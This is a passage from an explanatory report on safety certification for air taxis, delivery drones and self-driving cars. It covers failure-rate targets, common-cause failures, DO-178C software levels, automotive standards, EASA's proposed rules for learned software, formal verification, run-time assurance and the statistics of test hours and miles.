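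Real multirotors have trouble meeting EASA's limit. *Battery-electric powertrain system design for the HorizonUAM multirotor air taxi concept* (Jäger, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) collects published estimates for four-rotor aircraft. A 2019 estimate was about one failure in 1,250 hours. The same research group published improved designs in 2021. It estimated that the worst version without shafts linking the rotors would still fail catastrophically about once in 57,000 hours, compared with once in 560 million hours for a version in which shafts let the motors drive one another's rotors. Jäger and colleagues, at the German aerospace centre DLR, concluded that a sensible design with four rotors alone could hardly meet EASA's limit. After they added two pusher propellers and many protective measures, the calculated failure rate met the limit. Their safety analysis left out the battery management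 system and the cooling system, although the 2021 study had identified cooling as critical.

The FAA does not treat such calculations as exact. Because data on component failures are rarely precise, it may accept a result up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. Its guidance does not assign probabilities to crew errors because the agency considers that infeasible.

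### How one cause defeats the multiplication

Suppose that all three flight computers share a cooling system, and that about once in a million hours it fails and overheats all of them. The table gave the computers a joint failure rate of 0.001 per billion hours. The true rate is about 1,000 per billion hours, a million times higher. Adding a fourth computer to the same cooling system would make the calculated rate 10,000 times smaller but would not change the true rate.

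Even a very rare shared cause can push the tree over its limit. The other two rows of the table leave room for the three computers to fail together about 0.54 times per billion hours. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, at most about one in 180,000 of its failures can also disable the other two. No maker will see that many failures of a new computer before certification, so makers cannot measure this fraction and have to look for the shared causes and remove them.

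The FAA and EASA apply their ban on catastrophic single failures to any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. The shared cooling system would therefore be unacceptable even if it failed only once in ten billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, but it does not let the maker use probabilities to justify the exception.

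To find shared causes, the engineers carry out three kinds of study:

- A zonal analysis covers what sits next to what. On the air taxi, it might find that cables from both power networks run through the same arm, where one chafing bracket could cut them.
- A particular risk analysis covers events from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a lightning strike, a battery fire or a broken rotor blade that hits the next motor.
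- A common mode analysis looks for mistakes repeated in every copy, such as a connector that a mechanic has fitted the wrong way round on all three computers.

The usual remedies are to separate the parts, shield them or build them differently from one another. These studies depend on somebody thinking of the cause, which is harder with a new type of aircraft. EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) is meant to help eVTOL makers apply common mode analysis to their lift and thrust systems. EUROCAE's December 2025 draft of the next version adds to the original examples, which cover propellers and batteries.

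Hidden failures also undermine the calculation. If one power network can fail undetected and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 1% chance that it has already failed when a flight begins. The chance of losing all power is then about one in five million per hour, 500 times the figure in the table. The FAA wants makers to eliminate such failures where they can and prefers automatic monitoring to scheduled checks. EASA says eVTOL designers should avoid any catastrophic pair of failures in which one can stay hidden.

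EASA also requires the aircraft to meet the target without credit for a parachute, which is only a last resort. The maker must analyse the effects of the parachute opening by accident, which could itself be catastrophic. SORA, by contrast, gives drone operators credit for a parachute.

### Why software gets a level instead of a number

Software doesn't wear out as a motor does. An error in it is there from the time it is written and causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. The Certification Management Team, a group of American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators, points out in *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* that the developers probably did not anticipate those conditions, or they would have dealt with them during testing. Nobody can sensibly estimate how often unforeseen conditions will occur.

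If the air taxi's three computers run the same program on the same inputs, one error can stop all three at once. The regulators' group therefore wants manufacturers to include such errors in their fault trees, without assigning them probabilities, to find where one mistake could bring down the aircraft.

Aircraft makers and authorities had argued for years about whether careful development was enough. A group that met for three years, until April 2025, concluded that a maker needs both careful development and a design that can survive an error, though it accepted that complete protection may be impractical. Its report covers only large aeroplanes, but EASA takes a similar view of eVTOLs. EASA has seen cases in which an error in equipment developed to the strictest level made every affected unit fail at once.

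Designers can protect against this with a backup computer of a different make, running a simpler program that another team wrote. But separate teams can still make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program independently, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

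The level of care required in development, called the development assurance level, depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which an industry committee published in 2011.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with independent checking | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
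| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

Flight control software for an air taxi over a city is level A. EASA allows level C for the same function on a Category Basic eVTOL with no more than one passenger seat.

### What level A involves

Suppose the air taxi must rebalance its thrust within a tenth of a second after a rotor stops. At level A, the developers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, write code for each and write tests from the requirements. They keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests, so a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it. The developers must remove or justify any code that has no such link.

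Next, the team measures how much of the code its tests have exercised, which is called structural coverage. Take a rule that cuts the motors if the aircraft is on the ground and a stop command has arrived, or if it is in maintenance mode. At level C, one test in which the motors stop would be enough. At level A, the team must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests can do this:

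| On the ground | Stop command | Maintenance mode | Motors cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition affects the outcome. The first and third rows do the same for the stop command, and the last two for maintenance mode. Testing every combination would take eight tests here. For a decision with 20 conditions it would take more than a million, but 21 tests could be enough at level A.

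Gaps in test coverage often expose a forgotten requirement or unused code. But full coverage shows only that the program does what the requirements describe. If nobody considered that the ground sensor might stick, the program can pass every test and still cut the motors in flight when a stop command arrives by mistake.

Under DO-178C, independent checking means that someone other than the author reviews the work, and that person can work for the same company. The aviation authority then reviews the plans and samples the records, or authorises others to do so, who can be the maker's own employees. The FAA does not legally require DO-178C, and a maker may propose another method, but few do.

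### The road standards

The closest equivalent for cars is ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software. It began as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020). Engineers working on a function at level D, the strictest, also trace requirements, look for shared causes of failure and measure test coverage. However, the standard mostly recommends methods, and a company can justify using others.

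*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), an early comparison commissioned by NHTSA, examined ISO 26262, DO-178C, a military standard, the federal vehicle standards and two sets of rules for car software. Van Eikema Hommes noted that DO-178C grades software only by severity, while ISO 26262 also counts exposure and controllability. She suggested that severity alone could serve for car software too, and that ISO 26262 needed a precise definition of "unreasonable risk" and better data for grading exposure and controllability.

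Her comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the two standards written for the problems of automated driving. One is ISO 21448, finalised in 2022, which covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. For example, a fully working camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They also search for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified, usually by simulation and road testing, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation's failure analysis has no close counterpart to this standard, because it starts from equipment that stops working as intended.

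Under UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, a company writes a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. The case might claim that the car yields to pedestrians at night and divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the sensors detect a person in time and that the brakes can then stop the car. Test results and analyses support each smaller claim. The company must also state its assumptions, such as how well the streets are lit. UL 4600 contains long lists of topics, and the company must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard also requires measurements in service that would reveal a false claim, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

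These standards have different legal weight, and different people check the work:

| Standard | Legal status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Not compulsory, but the FAA and EASA accept it and most makers use it | Colleagues of the author, then the authority or people it has authorised |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Voluntary in the US; in Europe, a common way to prepare for type approval | The company or an assessor it hires; for type approval, also the authority's auditors |
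| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An independent assessor whom the company chooses |

A voluntary standard can acquire some official force. Under the UN's rule for automated lane-keeping, for example, the authority's auditors are expected to be competent in both ISO standards, although the maker does not have to follow them. Many car makers also write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme with independent assessments of self-driving companies' safety processes.

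More recent comparisons mostly criticize the road sector. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticizes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for regulating the process without setting a measurable level of safety, and car companies for certifying their own compliance. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a check by an independent body, so a company's own declaration would not qualify. They also found that most existing standards, in any industry, give little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty.

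### Do good records mean safe software?

The objection to process standards also applies to aviation. A record of 71 completed objectives shows that people worked carefully, but it does not measure how often the software will fail. Aviation allows hazardous failures about 100 times as often as catastrophic ones. Yet level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has only two more objectives than level B, for software whose failure could be hazardous, along with more independent checks and fuller test coverage. Nobody has shown that these additions make software 100 times more dependable. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, argues that following a prescribed process is not enough, and that developers should make explicit claims about their software and give direct evidence for them.

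Defenders reply that DO-178C is not meant to provide a failure rate, and even includes a warning against deriving one from a software level. They also point to the safety record of fly-by-wire airliners. That record is good evidence that the whole aviation system works, but it cannot separate the effect of the standard from that of experienced companies, cautious designs and trained pilots. A new company building its first pilotless aircraft may follow the standard without having those other safeguards. The process also depends on the original hazard assessment. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had classed the flight control function involved as less dangerous than it was.

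A different objection to safety cases is that a company can write one to persuade. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it could be dangerous instead. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

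Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), propose that the people writing a safety case search for reasons their argument might be wrong and record how they dealt with each one. Another reply is that every approach relies on an argument, and a safety case at least puts it in writing, where others can challenge it. Michael Holloway of NASA had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C in *Explicate '78* (2015) because the standard leaves most of it unstated.

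These replies are convincing only if someone with the power to reject the case reads it critically. A type-approval authority can reject a car maker's safety case, as the FAA can reject an aircraft maker's records. An assessor hired by a robotaxi company under UL 4600 can refuse to endorse its safety case, but no US federal rule would then keep the cars off the road.

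## Evidence for learned software and the limits placed around it

DO-178C depends on links between requirements, code and tests, and a neural network breaks them. The program is short, because it mostly multiplies and adds. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that training sets, and nobody can identify the weights that make it recognise a power line. Aviation authorities have mostly responded by keeping learned software out of the functions whose failure would kill people, whereas self-driving companies use it to drive the car.

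### What DO-178C cannot check

Engineers training a landing-site detector can require it to reject any patch of ground with a person on it. At level A they would then have to break this into detailed requirements, but nobody can describe every way a person might look from 40 metres up. They collect labelled photographs instead, so part of the requirement exists only as data. If no photograph shows a person under an umbrella, the requirement has a gap that a reviewer won't find by reading the documents. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats the trained network itself as the low-level requirement, which leaves the designer no way to trace it back to the higher-level requirements.

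Structural coverage fails for a different reason. The motor-cut rule in the previous section needed four tests because each condition could send the program down a different path. A network does practically the same arithmetic on every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty car park would be enough, even though it would not test whether the network can detect people.

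Once a network's weights are fixed, it gives the same answer to the same image every time. The uncertainty is about how it will respond to images unlike those in its training data. Ordinary code can reject an altitude of minus 5,000 metres with one comparison, but a photograph has no obvious valid range, and a detector trained on lawns and car parks will still assign a score to a frozen pond. Engineers also struggle to complete the failure analysis because they may be unable to identify the strange behaviour they are supposed to list.

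### Europe's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are general standards for all of aviation and respond to the EU's AI Act. EASA classifies a system mainly by how authority is divided between the system and people. The table's levels come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and the subdivision of Level 3 comes from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The detector examples are illustrations.

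| Level | Role of people | A landing-site detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person decides, with help | Highlights a patch on the pilot's screen |
| 2 | The system acts while a person oversees it | Steers to the patch while the pilot watches, ready to take over |
| 3A | The system acts; a person can still override it | Lands by itself; a supervisor of many aircraft can stop it |
| 3B | Nobody can override it | Lands by itself after the radio link has failed |

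The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Its central idea is learning assurance, which applies the discipline of DO-178C to the data and the training as well as to the code. For the detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The company defines the operational design domain of the learned part, for example daylight, no snow, heights of 10 to 100 metres and a camera tilted by less than 15 degrees.
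2. It collects images that represent the whole domain, checks the labels and records where each image came from.
3. It keeps the images for training separate from those for the final test.
4. It trains the network, measures its performance on the test images, and estimates how much worse it could do on images it has never processed.
5. It moves the network from the training computers to the aircraft's much smaller one, shows that the move has not degraded it, and tests it again.

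The second step is laborious. If the domain includes four kinds of light, five of weather, ten of surface, four seasons and five height bands, there are 4,000 combinations, and 100 test images of each would make 400,000. Some combinations, such as wet gravel in low winter sun, may be hard to find. A company could narrow the domain, but the aircraft would then need another way to land outside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers little guidance on deriving the network's domain from the aircraft's operating conditions. This matters because an image can fall outside the network's domain while the aircraft is still well within its operating conditions.

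After approval, the company must monitor the system in service through measurable indicators and records that an investigator could use. EASA told Halldale that it will not permit software to learn during operation in certified environments. The company may train an improved version on the ground with fleet data, but must put each version through a controlled change process. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" software, which is fixed, from "learning" software, which it regards as a matter for research.

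### What remains open when nobody is on board

Level 2 relies on a person who oversees the system while it acts. On a pilotless aircraft, that person is at the other end of a radio link. If the link drops during a descent, a detector approved at Level 2 operates at Level 3B, so it needs evidence for Level 3B from the start. CAAC faced the same difficulty with the EH216-S, which it required to keep flying safely without its crew. The European proposal has no standards for that case yet.

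Even when the link works, the remote supervisor may not provide much oversight. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It requires the system to explain its outputs to the user, which helps a pilot in a cockpit who has a few seconds to compare the explanation with the view outside. A supervisor of many aircraft may not have the time or the outside view to make that comparison.

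In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that explores Level 3 for the first time, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The paper is non-binding guidance, and consultation closed in August. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 3B until 2050. He does not speak for the agency, and a date that far off is weak evidence when the technology is changing this quickly.

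The restriction on severity becomes a constraint sooner. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below. That rules out flight control for an air taxi over a city, as well as a landing-site detector if an error could kill the passengers and nothing else would catch it. The maker also cannot claim a lower level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

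Some pilots want the restriction to be permanent. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that people should remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their separate demand that learned software meet the same standard as any other aircraft system is harder to dismiss.

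### Unfinished rules and standards

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general AI standards to each branch of aviation. Aircraft makers need this second proposal because it would connect those standards to the rules for certifying aircraft. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of 10 September 2026 EASA had not yet published it or answered the comments on the first proposal, which closed for comment in March. In the meantime, applicants can use EASA's 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on Levels 1 and 2, and agree special conditions with EASA for each project.

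The industry standard is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to the slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition will include uncrewed aircraft, but it will cover only networks trained on labelled examples before use. It will also stop at level C, so a company whose hazard assessment produces level A or B cannot use it.

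The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its roadmap recommends starting with functions of low criticality, and the first notable case was a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be enough at level D. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so both sides gained experience with the paperwork without putting anyone at much risk. This function is far less critical than landing an aircraft. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years, "with focused and deliberate research".

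### A runway network after dark

Some of that research examines what a level A argument would have to contain. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to steer itself along the runway after touchdown. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way its nose points. The images came from a simulated Cessna Caravan on one runway, and the networks had already been trained on them in different lighting. The table shows errors on test images. Each score combines the squared errors in position and heading, so a score four times as high means errors about twice as large.

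| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on afternoon images performs well in the morning and under cloud, but its score is about 20 times worse at night, so a company that tested it only by day might wrongly think it reliable. Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the night score is still four to six times worse than the daytime ones. An average over the four conditions, about 6.4, would hide this, so a certifier needs separate results for each part of the operational design domain. The runway and the aircraft were the same throughout, so the table cannot show how the network would perform at another airport.

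Even if a network had made no serious errors on the 26,396 test images, the result would show only that its serious error rate was below about one in 8,800 images, at the usual 95% confidence. A camera taking ten images a second takes 8,800 in about 15 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent, and frames taken one second apart on the same runway are not.

The design in the study has three cameras, each feeding its own network. Multiplying the three networks' failure rates would be a mistake, because darkness affects all three cameras at once. Each network also has a filter that discards unfamiliar images. The filter prevents some wrong answers by giving no answer, but Paul and colleagues class the loss of all steering data during landing as catastrophic, just like misleading data, so the filter helps only if something else can then steer.

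Paul and colleagues replace DO-178C's objectives with three "overarching properties" that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative. The maker must show that the stated requirements describe what people actually need (intent), that the product meets them in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). A reviewer can check ordinary code for extra behaviour line by line, but a neural network has no such lines to check, and the FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

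### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can replace a sample of tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a given range. The best-known aviation example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict", in tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, together under three megabytes, to imitate the tables. Guy Katz and four colleagues then checked the networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

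Each network has 300 units, and each unit is either switched off or passes its value on, so there are 2^300 possible patterns of units, too many to check one by one. Within a single pattern, however, the network is a set of linear equations. The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks a rule, splitting the problem by pattern only where it has to. If no such input exists, the rule is proved.

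One rule was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and closing fast. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks covered by this rule obey it. For some other rules, it found inputs that made a network break the rule. These inputs are also useful results, since ordinary testing could easily have missed them. In a few cases, Reluplex ran out of time.

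This works because distance, angle and speed are numbers with a clear meaning, so engineers can write the rule as a set of inequalities. No one can write "there is a person in the grass" as inequalities on pixel brightness. For cameras, researchers usually prove something weaker, such as that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%. That covers slight noise but not larger changes, such as an umbrella appearing in the image. Newer verification programs can handle networks with millions of weights, so size matters less than it did in 2017. The runway network in the GE study was tiny because its creators had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 pixels to make it easier to verify. For the same runway, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) worked around the problem of describing images as inequalities. They trained a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's position,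 then verified the two networks together. Their proof covers every image the generator can make, and its value depends on how closely those images match real ones.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

If nobody can prove that a network is always right, engineers can try to make its mistakes harmless. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) wrote that it could not yet prescribe a way to resolve the safety problems of AI "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the system around the AI. The main form is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a safe backup when the function goes outside set limits.

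Suppose a delivery drone uses the landing-site detector to choose a spot in a customer's garden. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The detector proposes a spot, and the drone descends towards it at two metres per second.
2. Ten times a second, the monitor runs a few checks in conventional code. It checks that the spot is inside the customer's plot on a stored map, that a laser scanner measures flat ground with nothing moving on it, that the spot has not jumped by more than half a metre in the last second, and that the battery can still get the drone home.
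3. If any check fails, a switch disconnects the detector.
4. The backup, also in conventional code, stops the descent, climbs and flies home along a stored route.

The monitor has to catch the dangerous proposals. If the detector picks a bad spot once in 1,000 deliveries, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those, the drone lands badly once in a million deliveries. For a company making 1,000 deliveries a day, that is about once in three years. This estimate also assumes that the errors are independent. If the scanner tends to misjudge the same spots as the detector, and the monitor misses one in ten, the company has a bad landing every ten days. The monitor should therefore use a different sensor from the detector. Even then, someone lying still on the lawn may look like flat ground to a scanner, and a monitor that could reliably recognise people would probably need a network of its own.

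The company must also prove that the monitor acts early enough. If it takes 0.8 seconds to notice a problem, switch over and change the motors' thrust, the drone descends another 1.6 metres, and slowing to a stop at two metres per second squared takes one metre more. The backup therefore cannot protect a child who runs underneath when the drone is less than 2.6 metres above her head. Wing avoids much of this problem by hovering at about seven metres and lowering the parcel on a line. But a monitor that trips too often will send parcels home, and the company will be tempted to loosen the monitor's limits.

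The switch between the main and backup controllers must leave exactly one in charge, and it must not flip back and forth or fail unnoticed. The drone can test the switch before every flight to check that it has not jammed. The backup must work from every position and speed at which it might take over, including in a gust with a half-empty battery.

The FAA also asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system. In this example, the answer is that the backup is safe but never delivers anything. That is a good answer for a delivery drone, but a much weaker one for an air taxi that has lost power and must land off its route. Such an aircraft needs the detector most, and it may not have enough energy to reach a known helipad, in which case run-time assurance has no backup to switch to.

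The US Air Force has used the same arrangement since 2014 to protect human pilots. A system on the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, at the last moment before a predicted collision, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. Detecting hills this way is much easier than finding people in a garden, because the hills are already on the map.

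### How self-driving companies argue for learned software

A robotaxi needs learned software in its critical functions because nobody has managed to write explicit rules for recognising everything on a city street. Neural networks identify cyclists, predict where they will go and increasingly choose the car's path. The car could not drive if its learned software were restricted to an equivalent of level C.

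Self-driving car developers also put simple checks around the network. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed explicit safety rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, 2017). The safe gap between two cars is the distance the rear car covers while reacting, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 108 km/h and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes half a second to react, during which it may still be accelerating at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The safe gap is about 79 metres.

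15 + 120 − 56 = 79 metres

If the learned planner lets the gap shrink below 79 metres, the rule makes the car brake. A reviewer can check this calculation in a minute. But it assumes that the car has measured the gap correctly, and it does not protect a cyclist whom the perception network has missed. Mobileye addresses this by building one picture of the road from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar, which helps as long as fog or glare does not affect both. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a layer on the car that checks the paths its learned software generates.

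The rest of the argument goes into a safety case of the kind UL 4600 describes. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), Waymo divides the hazards into those from the equipment, from how the car behaves in traffic and from running the service. Engineers test the networks on labelled scenes, run new software through simulated traffic, and compare its behaviour with that of a good driver. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers much the same ground as learning assurance but has no equivalent of the ban on levels A and B.

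The main evidence that the networks are good enough is therefore mileage and the safety record, which only exist once cars are on the road. This evidence may also describe software that the company has since replaced, because a robotaxi company can retrain its networks and release a new version every few weeks. It relies on simulation to show that the new version is no worse. For aircraft, the FAA expects new assurance work for each version, which protects against bad updates but also delays good ones.

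### Solved or avoided?

Aviation has not solved the problem of learned software in critical functions. Regulators have ruled out such software for now, and the companies closest to carrying passengers have designed aircraft that don't need it. The EH216-S follows a route its crew chose in advance. Wisk describes the decision-making software of its Generation 6 aircraft as logic-driven and procedural, with people supervising. Reliable Robotics said in 2023 that the FAA had accepted its certification plan for the Caravan without special conditions or exemptions.

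This is a reasonable way to avoid the problem. Between two known landing pads, an aircraft needs its position, height and speed and the location of other traffic, which conventional instruments can supply. EASA's requirement that an air taxi always have a landing site within reach also removes most of the need to find one by camera. But the operator has to pay for more landing sites and give up routes that lack them. A car company could do the equivalent only by building separate roads, as some airports have done for driverless shuttles.

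Delivery drones go to a different garden each time, and Amazon has described training its drones' vision software to recognise people, animals and obstacles at the delivery point. The FAA considers small uncrewed aircraft ideal for gaining early experience with AI, and suggests that design assurance level D may be enough for them even in systems that could cause loss of control. For an air taxi, the same failure would call for level A, the strictest. A small drone does less damage than an air taxi when it crashes, but many more drones will probably be flying over homes.

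## What test hours and test miles can show

The most direct evidence about a new aircraft comes from flying it for a long time and counting what goes wrong. Flying tests all the parts together, including in combinations that no analyst thought of, and it works even if nobody can read the software. A company can fly a small drone for enough hours to support a modest safety claim, but flying an air taxi for enough hours to support a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take thousands of years.

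### The rule of three

Suppose a drone loses control at random, on average once in 1,000 hours. Its chance of getting through any one hour without losing control is 0.999, so its chance of getting through 3,000 hours is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. If a company has flown 3,000 hours without losing control, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

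In general, if the rate is r per hour, the chance of no events in n hours is about e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 0.05 makes rn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The upper limit on the rate is therefore:

r ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an event happens at most once per million hours takes about 3 million event-free hours. Showing a rate of at most one per billion hours takes about 3 billion. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about three and a half years to log the first total and about 3,400 years to log the second. The same rule applies to miles, flights and test images.

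Raising the confidence level to 99% makes little difference, since the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test changes the 3 to 4.7. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a nearly perfect drone and a barely adequate one can both finish the test without a failure and get the same limit. The rule also assumes that the test resembles service, so flights made only on calm days don't show how often the drone would fail in strong wind.

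### Software that almost never fails

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A single copy on a test bench would run for more than a million years before its expected first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

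Companies normally fix a fault when a test reveals it, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this decline for an experimental program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one fix to under 0.1% after six. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Later fixes are less valuable because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the new version for a long time. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again with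 every release, so a robotaxi company that updates its software every few weeks has only those weeks to build up hours on each version.

Running several independently written programs side by side does not solve the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in several billion hours if their failures were unrelated. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would believe the system to be several hundred times more reliable than it is.

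Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Regulators could lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on measuring whether software meets it. With DO-178C, aviation took the second option. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying software by a method that cannot show the software achieves it. Defenders of the standard use the same arithmetic to argue that certifying without a number is right, because nobody could verify the number. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that the doubt remains when engineers stop expressing it as a probability, and that without probabilities nobody can settle which set of practices gives better assurance.

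### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. At the time, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table gives the test miles a company would need for 95% confidence. The second row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
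|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275-million-mile figure assumes that the cars kill nobody over a distance in which human drivers would have killed three people. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. By the same formula, the smaller 10% improvement at which Kalra and Groves would allow self-driving cars takes about 51 billion miles to demonstrate, so no regulator could verify it before allowing the cars on the road.

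Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a car company can learn something useful within a few million miles. But it then has to assume that fewer minor crashes mean fewer fatal ones, which is plausible but not certain. Driving 275 million miles at 25 mph takes 11 million hours, and showing that an aircraft has no more than one failure in a billion hours takes about 270 times as long.

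In 2016, no test fleet had as many as 100 cars. Commercial robotaxi fleets now cover such distances much faster, but with members of the public in and around the cars. Kalra and Paddock more or less expected this. They concluded that nobody could fully establish the cars' safety before public use, and recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

### What can replace missing hours

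Engineers have several ways to manage with fewer hours. Each adds an assumption that the hours themselves would have tested.

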